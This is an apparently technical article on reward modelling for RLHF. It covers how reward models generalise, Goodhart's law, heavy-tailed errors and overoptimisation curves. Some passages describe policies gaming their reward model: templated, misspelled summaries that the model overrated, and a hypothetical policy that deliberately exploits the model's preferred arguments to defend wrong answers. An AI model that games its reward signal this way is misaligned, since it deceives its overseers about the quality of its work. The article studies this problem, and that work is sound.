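Δr = η(1 − p) · h·(h₊ − h₋)

Here η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gave the correct choice. The words of the new response affect this change only through h. If the backbone maps a paraphrase to nearly the same vector as the preferred response, the paraphrase's score usually rises too, even if the two share no words.

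For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is the dot product of the hidden vectors just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For token a in the new response and token b in the preferred training response, the coefficient is:

c = [a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σᵥ π(v | context of a) · π(v | context of b)

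The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The terms for the rejected response have the same form but the opposite sign.

Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "yes" and "certainly" in both places, and the preferred training response has "yes". If the new response also has "yes", then c = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If it has "certainly", then c = 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. When the hidden vectors are similar, the update raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "certainly", although they mean the same thing. The probabilities of the two words in the same place already add up to 1, so they can't both rise.

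Razin and colleagues also proved a stronger result for single-token responses. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two tokens after the same prompt, so training changes only the output-layer rows for tokens in the training pairs. If neither token in a test pair appeared in training, an implicit model gives both the same score, and its accuracy is exactly 50% however good the backbone is. An explicit model can still rank the pair correctly if the hidden vectors separate good responses from bad ones in a consistent direction.

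A small experiment showed the same effect in longer responses, with the whole network trained. The researchers trained reward models to prefer agreement when a prompt asks whether a language model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses used phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones phrases such as "My judgement: no". The test responses used new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the scores of the new wordings in the wrong direction.

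Others had suggested a different reason for the weakness of implicit models. Raising a response's score also makes the model more likely to write it, so an implicit model might have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The group tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. A solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, implicit models picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and explicit models 98.0%, even though the implicit models couldn't write a single correct route themselves.

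A model can rank correct routes above wrong ones and still almost never write them, because the score depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. Training could triple the probability of every correct route, which would be enough to rank them higher, but a route that started at one in a billion would still have a probability of only three in a billion.

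### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

The main experiment used six instruction-tuned language models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Razin and colleagues turned each of them into all three kinds of reward model. They trained the whole network on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and repeated the training with three random seeds. For the tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and three other test sets covered mathematics and code. The table gives average accuracy on each set.

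| Test set | Change | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, French | Language | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Language | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | Subject | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | Subject | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
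| RewardBench code | Subject | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

Explicit models were more accurate than implicit ones on all four versions of the chat data, but their accuracy fell more on the paraphrases and translations. The average drop was 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models, which started out less accurate. Razin and colleagues point out that even the unaltered test responses use different words from the training responses, so a model that depends on particular words is at a disadvantage even on those.

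When the subject changed, implicit models did as well as or better than explicit ones. Over the three sets, implicit models averaged 72.0% and explicit models 62.1%. The theory doesn't predict this advantage, and its cause is unknown.

The largest gap, on RewardBench mathematics, deserves caution because the correct and incorrect solutions in those pairs always use different formats. Even a slight preference for one format would change a model's accuracy, regardless of how well it judges the mathematics. On RewardMATH, another mathematics benchmark, the two kinds of model were equally accurate. On the code pairs, implicit models scored almost eight points higher.

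Generative models performed much like explicit ones. They were about four points less accurate on familiar chat, slightly more accurate on the translations, and equally bad at mathematics. The group had them answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. Generative reward models that reason in writing could work through the mathematics before giving a verdict, so these results are weak evidence of how well they would do.

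Explicit models also scored the two responses in a pair further apart, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations on the unaltered chat data, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Larger gaps give reinforcement learning a stronger signal.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. All three kinds of model reached 97% to 98% accuracy on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, explicit models scored 98.8% and generative models 91.8%, but implicit models scored only 51.5%. On the unaltered chat pairs, explicit models scored 48.7%, generative models 54.0% and implicit models 47.5%, so none of the three had learned much about chat from mathematics.

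These reward models were small and were trained on far less data than the leading ones, so their exact scores may not carry over. Each test set had only 200 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about three points. The differences between explicit and implicit models on paraphrases are much larger than that, and the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons.

### From one preference dataset to another

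Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the labels. A developer who trains a reward model on one public dataset may need it to work on conversations with different users, kinds of answer and labelling instructions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when all three change together.

Each reward model was trained on one of six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested on the other two in the same group. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained with LoRA on the original labels of each helpfulness dataset.

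| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Comparisons are fair only within a column, because the test sets differ in difficulty. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.3 points. But a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% on that test set. So about 6.7 points of the drop reflect a harder or noisier test, and the other 11.6 come from training on different data.

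By this measure, accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points across all six datasets and two model families. The drop was about 8.4 points on the helpfulness datasets, which implies a drop of about 2 points on the harmlessness datasets. This difference may arise because people agree more on what is harmful than on what is helpful, though the study didn't test this.

The datasets differ in many ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both of those datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from labellers disagreeing about which response is better. If two groups of labellers used different standards, a reward model that had learned the first group's preferences perfectly would still lose accuracy on the second group's pairs.

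The study's main subject was *weak-to-strong* training, a way to study what might happen when people are less able to judge responses than the model they are training. A small reward model stands in for the people. The researchers trained this teacher on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger student on its labels. The teacher's label for each pair was a probability q, and the student's own probability p was trained to match it:

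L_pref = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Students trained this way often beat their teachers on the source dataset but sometimes gained little elsewhere. Le and colleagues suspected that training had pulled the student's hidden vectors toward features that were useful only for the source data. Their remedy, Anchor, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and penalises the distance between the two models' vectors:

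L = L_pref + λ(D(x, y₁) + D(x, y₂)), with D(x, y) = (1 / Td) Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ⁰‖²

Here hₜ and hₜ⁰ are the student's and the frozen copy's last-layer vectors for token t of the response, T is the number of tokens in the response, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training, so scoring takes no extra compute. Training took about 14% longer in a representative run.

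The next table compares reward models trained on HelpSteer3, with Llama 3.2 1B as the teacher.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| 8B student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| 8B student, teacher's labels and Anchor | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| 8B model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

With Anchor, the student did as well on Anthropic Helpful as a model trained on the original labels. Anchor resembles the regulariser in Yang and colleagues' GRMs, which also keeps the backbone close to its pretrained state, but through the language head.

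Simpler ways of limiting the change helped less than Anchor on Anthropic Helpful. Stopping early, lowering the LoRA rank, scaling back the finished update, or penalising changes to the weights instead of the hidden vectors left the student 2.9 to 4.2 points above its teacher, compared with 8.2 points for Anchor. On UltraFeedback, the penalty on weights did better than Anchor, with a gain of 9.0 points against 7.9.

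Anchor worked best at the weakest of the three strengths the group tried, λ = 10⁻⁴, so the best value may be lower. In a small selection test, the student trained with Anchor also picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 2.2 percentage points more often than the plain student did. The results don't show how much Anchor would help an ordinary reward model trained on human labels, because all the students learned from a teacher's labels.

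Label quality was a smaller problem than the change of dataset. Averaged over all the transfers, using a teacher's labels instead of the original ones lowered accuracy by 1.15 points for the plain student and 0.23 points for the student with Anchor. The change of dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels.

In one case, neither good labels nor a larger model improved accuracy. Among Qwen3 models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.4%, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels scored 58.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter student with Anchor scored 56.8%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't fix this.

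## Why does optimising a policy make the reward model less accurate?

Optimisation makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that the reward model scores too highly, so the reward model is wrong about a larger share of the policy's responses. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a score can make it a worse measure of the goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, optimisation increases something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. In *adversarial* Goodhart,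 an agent with other aims manipulates the score.

### Selecting for random error

Suppose a response's score U is its true quality V plus an error X, and that V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. Half of any gain in the score is then real. If a response scores four points above average, its expected quality is two points above average, and the other two points are error. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

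E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter of the gain in score is a gain in quality, on average. Random error of this kind makes the optimised score overestimate quality, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. A developer who knew both variances could correct the score by shrinking it toward the average, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat.

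A reward model's on-policy accuracy can fall even while the policy improves. If response quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs from the reference model correctly. Among the 1% of responses with the highest scores, it ranks only about 59% of pairs correctly, because the scores are close together and errors affect the order more. Yet the average quality of these responses is 1.9 standard deviations above the reference model's mean. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, in which the correlation between score and quality approaches zero as selection gets stricter, while quality keeps rising.

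Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that error is independent of quality. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the real share of a gain in the score is approximately:

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

This is negative only if c is below −Var(V). Var(V) + c is the covariance between quality and score, so the reward model would then have to be worse than guessing on the reference model's responses. Normal errors therefore can't explain why quality falls when the reward model starts out better than chance. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments and concluded that some other mechanism must have caused it.

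Limited data can stop quality from rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagined a large set of possible responses with independent, normally distributed qualities. They proved that no policy can gain more than:

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term is 7.6, so increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 nats can't raise the ceiling above 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to about 4.5σ.

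The assumption that responses' qualities are independent fits language models poorly. If it held, comparing two responses would give the reward model no information about a third, yet developers start from a pretrained backbone so that the reward model can generalise to new responses. The exact ceiling therefore shouldn't be taken literally.

### Extrapolating beyond the training responses

A reward model can also be nearly perfect on its training data and fail completely elsewhere. Suppose a response's true quality depends only on its length x, measured in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x². The lengths of the training responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model can learn only a straight line, and the least-squares fit is 3x + 1/6.

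| Length x | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.17 |

For responses with lengths between 0 and 1, the reward model's score is never off by more than 0.17, and the model ranks every pair correctly. It also ranks every pair correctly between 1 and 2, even though its training data had no responses of that length. It ranks half the pairs correctly between 1.5 and 2.5, and none between 2 and 3.

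A policy optimised on this score would write longer and longer responses. Their quality would rise until x = 2 and then fall, returning to its starting level at x = 4. A response of length 3 is worse than one of length 2 but scores three points higher, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model assigns a 95% probability to it being the better response.

No test on pairs between 0 and 1 could reveal the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal Goodhart *model insufficiency*, where a simple formula works in the observed range because the terms it leaves out are small there. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, where the relationship changes beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure. A reward model that cuts off long inputs has a similar boundary at the cutoff length.

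Length is also the usual example in practice. If longer answers in the training data are generally better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason quality fell in their study, though they didn't isolate its effect.

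The translated and paraphrased test sets discussed earlier were fixed in advance, but the responses of an optimised policy depend on the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the reward model's error as *decision-dependent*, because optimisation changes which responses the model must extrapolate to. A fixed set of difficult pairs therefore can't cover every overrated feature the policy might move toward. If a developer corrects the reward model's preference for length, for example, the policy may move toward another feature that the model overrates, such as a confident tone.

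### When the best parameters depend on the policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argued in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited data from the reference model may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate as optimisation changes the policy.

Let L(θ; π) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by policy π. With unlimited comparisons from the reference model π₀, training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise L(θ; π₀). Once the policy has changed to π, the best parameters are instead those that minimise L(θ; π). Call these θ₁. By definition:

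L(θ₀; π) ≥ L(θ₁; π)

The two sides are equal if the policy hasn't changed, and usually differ if it has. When they differ, θ₀ is the wrong target, and collecting more pairs from the reference model only brings the trained parameters closer to it. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*. Because the policy's updates depend on the reward model's scores, the updates are generally inconsistent too, and training may never reach the best policy.

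In the straight-line example, the best slope falls from 3 for lengths between 0 and 1 to 1 for lengths between 1 and 2, and to −1 for lengths between 2 and 3. Between 1 and 2, the old slope of 3 is too steep but still ranks every pair correctly, so a higher loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy or a worse policy. Between 2 and 3, the old slope has the wrong sign.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the argument with a policy that chooses points on a plane. The true reward was a surface with many peaks, and the reward model was a small neural network with only four hidden units. It was accurate near the policy's starting point, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. The group chose a surface too complicated for the network to represent, so the example shows how the failure happens but not how large it is in language models. (Their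 remedy was to reweight the original pairs to resemble the current policy's responses.)

The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward. If one does, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, those parameters minimise the loss for every policy. In the length example, a reward model that also had an x² term would learn 4x − x² and be right at every length. The training responses must vary enough to determine the parameters. With unlimited data this is a mild condition, because language models give every possible response some probability.

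Even this model would extrapolate badly with limited data. If it learned the curve from many noisy ratings of lengths between 0 and 1, its typical error at x = 3 would be about 55 times its error at x = 0.5. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, the model would need about 3,000 times as much data to be as accurate at x = 3 as it was at x = 0.5.

The assumption clearly fits a reward model with a frozen backbone. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, more data barely improved such a model even on familiar pairs. Whether the assumption fits a large network trained in full is less clear, because such a network can represent far more complicated functions. Human choices probably don't follow any single score exactly, since labellers disagree, but nobody knows how much error this causes after optimisation. Real reward models also learn from limited data, so extrapolation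 may be the larger problem in practice.

### Padding and manipulation

Causal Goodhart can occur without any unusual responses. Suppose people prefer informative answers, and informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model may learn to reward length because length is easier to detect than informativeness. A policy can then raise its score by making its answers longer without making them more informative.

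Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it only selects among responses the reference model already writes. Among those responses, longer ones still tend to contain more information, so picking them brings some real improvement. Reinforcement learning can break this correlation by changing the policy so that it adds length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like random error in their experiments, with the score rising faster than quality.

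Optimisation does more damage if people dislike the spurious feature that raises the reward model's score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the score as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious part. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in later responses, optimisation can favour responses that are high only in the spurious part. In the paper's simple example, this lowers the rate at which people accept the responses, although the score looked predictive in training.

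In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately exploits the reward model. For example, it might recognise which kinds of argument the reward model scores highly and use them to defend a wrong answer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their GPT-3-based models too weak for such strategies and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable models. Today's policies are far more capable, so developers can't safely assume that adversarial Goodhart is absent.

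### Rare errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, where the reward model should be most accurate. But a reward model can have a tiny average error there and still send the policy somewhere bad. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose all responses deserve the same score except one useless response, which the reference model writes once in a million times. The reward model mistakenly scores it 20 points higher than the rest. Its average error on the reference model's responses is at most 0.00002 points, and a test set of ordinary size would almost certainly not contain the useless response. But with β = 1, the formula multiplies that response's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, relative to the others, so the optimal policy writes it 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.05,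 the value Ackermann and colleagues used, a mistake of one point would have the same effect.

Larger errors can defeat the penalty in a different way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential function:

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than x points is 1/x³. One in a billion of the reference model's responses is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.15 nats. A policy that writes responses overrated by more than a million points once in every 100,000 times gains at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003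 nats. Almost all of its responses are like the reference model's, so its true quality hardly changes. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one point, raising the average error by 10 points would take a divergence of at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With light tails, the gain in average score must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does. If error and quality are also independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit.

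El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the effect of optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it is harmful. In a heavy-tailed example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where low-quality responses tend to have the largest errors, selecting for ever higher scores drives quality to its minimum.

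A reward model's errors aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because they can't grow without limit. There are finitely many responses up to a given length, and the normalisation before the reward head also limits the scores. In practice, the policy can still exploit very large errors if they are common enough.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The group also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable under the original policy. Changing the policy to write it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about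 0.02.

This is moderately good evidence against catastrophic errors in that reward model. But 16,000 samples are unlikely to include an error that occurs once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A light-tailed score is also weak evidence about whether errors depend on quality.

Even if a catastrophic policy exists, reinforcement learning may not find it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that in policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, reward model errors on responses the starting policy almost never writes have little effect on training, because a response's influence on each update is proportional to its probability. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and scores between −1 and 1, and its guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. But the basic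 point applies more widely, since an algorithm that learns from samples can't directly reinforce a response it never samples. It is more likely to exploit a flaw that already appears in one of every thousand responses.

Shang and colleagues also found that underrating a response is usually harmless if its score is below the policy's average, unless it is one of the best responses. Such errors can help by steering the policy away from mediocre responses it would otherwise settle on. Overrating is more dangerous because training makes overrated responses more common.

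Scores in the tests were roughly light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, though they don't rule out heavier tails in Gao and colleagues' reward models. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, in which case it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2.

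| Score | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

A score of 2 often belongs to a response that really is that good. Responses with a true quality of 4 are so rare that a score of 4 almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error. As the score rises further, direct calculation shows that average quality slowly climbs toward 1, although Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to zero. Either way, average quality falls as the score rises over some range, even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed and every response comes from the reference model.

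*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every response causes no decline in quality. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Theory alone can't predict which of these a particular reward model will produce, because that depends on how its errors relate to quality in the responses that optimisation favours.

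## What happens to true quality as the policy is optimised harder?

True quality usually rises at first, then levels off and falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges in 2020. Later researchers replaced the judges with a large reward model, which let them measure the curve closely enough to fit formulas to it.

### Summaries judged by people

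Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed near the reference model and others moved far away. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for the same posts.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for the summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions, then declined. Eventually, the predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

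The group published samples from a policy about 250 nats from the reference model, whereas their final policies were only 14 and 18 nats away. One Reddit user had complained that a landlord still hadn't repaired a broken fridge after a month. The policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts used much the same template, with the same misspellings and a plea for help at the end, but still gave the rough gist of each post. The policy had apparently found a style that the reward model overrated and applied it to almost everything.

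The problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. The group used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to select summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner than with any of their reward models, and at a much lower level.

Milder optimisation also reduced the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of summary pairs written by the supervised policy of the same size, but on only 62.3% of pairs written by the policy after reinforcement learning. Agreement among labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the second set of pairs was harder for people to judge too. People clearly preferred the optimised policy's summaries, so quality had not fallen along with accuracy.

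### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Mapping the curve in detail with human judgments is too expensive. Measuring one policy's win rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 625 comparisons. Testing the policy at ten stages of training for each of ten reward models would take 62,500, nearly as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected in their whole project.

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the *gold* model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked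 the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well, with d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R(d) is the average gold score. The number α controls the initial gain, and β controls how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. (This β is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.) The group found the formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory.

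A short calculation explains the KL formula for best-of-n given earlier. Rank the reference model's responses by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single response is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses. For these responses the average of log u is −1/n, so:

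KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. If the reference model sometimes gives the same response more than once, the true divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted gold scores well in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data already seen, although d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each curve and checking it against the rest. This formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

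The proxy scores were harder to describe. They rose roughly in proportion to d, but the group found no formula that fitted them satisfactorily.

### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at:

d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives:

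d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · exp(α/β − 1)

The next table applies these formulas to made-up coefficients.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, best-of-n reaches its peak at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so the compute needed for sampling limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

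They also found that PPO needed many more nats than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to make it fall. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human judges. At a given average reward, summaries from PPO and best-of-n were about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the reference model.

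Ten nats of KL divergence under PPO does not represent the same amount of optimisation as ten nats under best-of-n. Some changes to a policy, such as using different but equally good phrases, add to the KL divergence without affecting the reward model's score or true quality, while a small change in the right place can have a large effect on both.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, so small reductions have a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 would move the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raise the gain from 1.79 to 2.24. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret its fall as a sign that larger reward models are more robust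 to unfamiliar responses.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though α and β followed a less regular pattern. The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons mentioned earlier, below which reward models barely beat chance, was much the same at every size. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the number of training updates:

| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs |
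|---|---|
| Equal scores for all responses | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Surprisingly, larger models didn't need fewer comparisons to start learning. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and the group warned that it might be specific to their set-up. The figure of 2,000 comparisons is therefore a poor guide for a modern pretrained model.

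The group also suspected that reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through model size or training data. Their results weakly supported this.

Policy size had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model noticeably faster. This isn't strong evidence about today's policies, because only two sizes were tested and neither model was capable of deliberate manipulation.

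At any given distance from the initial policy, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early, so it is useful only if the developer chooses a penalty that stops the policy near the gold score's peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

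### Collecting new comparisons along the way

Developers can also interrupt optimisation, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is:

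R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gain. In the reinforcement-learning example, covering the distance to the old peak in four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. The new peak would also be four times as far away and four times as high, because each round could repeat the full gain of the first.

That can't continue forever, and the group expected the formula to break down when the rounds became too short or too numerous. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a much smaller policy. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained, and with most methods the gains flattened after the third round. Some of their methods returned the policy to its starting point before each round, so this isn't an exact test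 of the formula, but it suggests that later rounds improve the policy less than the first.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons. Their answer rests on the ceiling on the gain given in the previous section. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, this ceiling grows like √min(log M, K), leaving out constants, because the proof finds two limits on the gain and the smaller one applies.

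The first limit comes from the KL budget. A policy that knows nothing about quality gets average responses. For any positive number t, an inequality from information theory shows that a policy within K nats of it gains at most:

K/t + tσ²/2

This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses suit a given prompt, about 2pM of these are candidates. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these candidates. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

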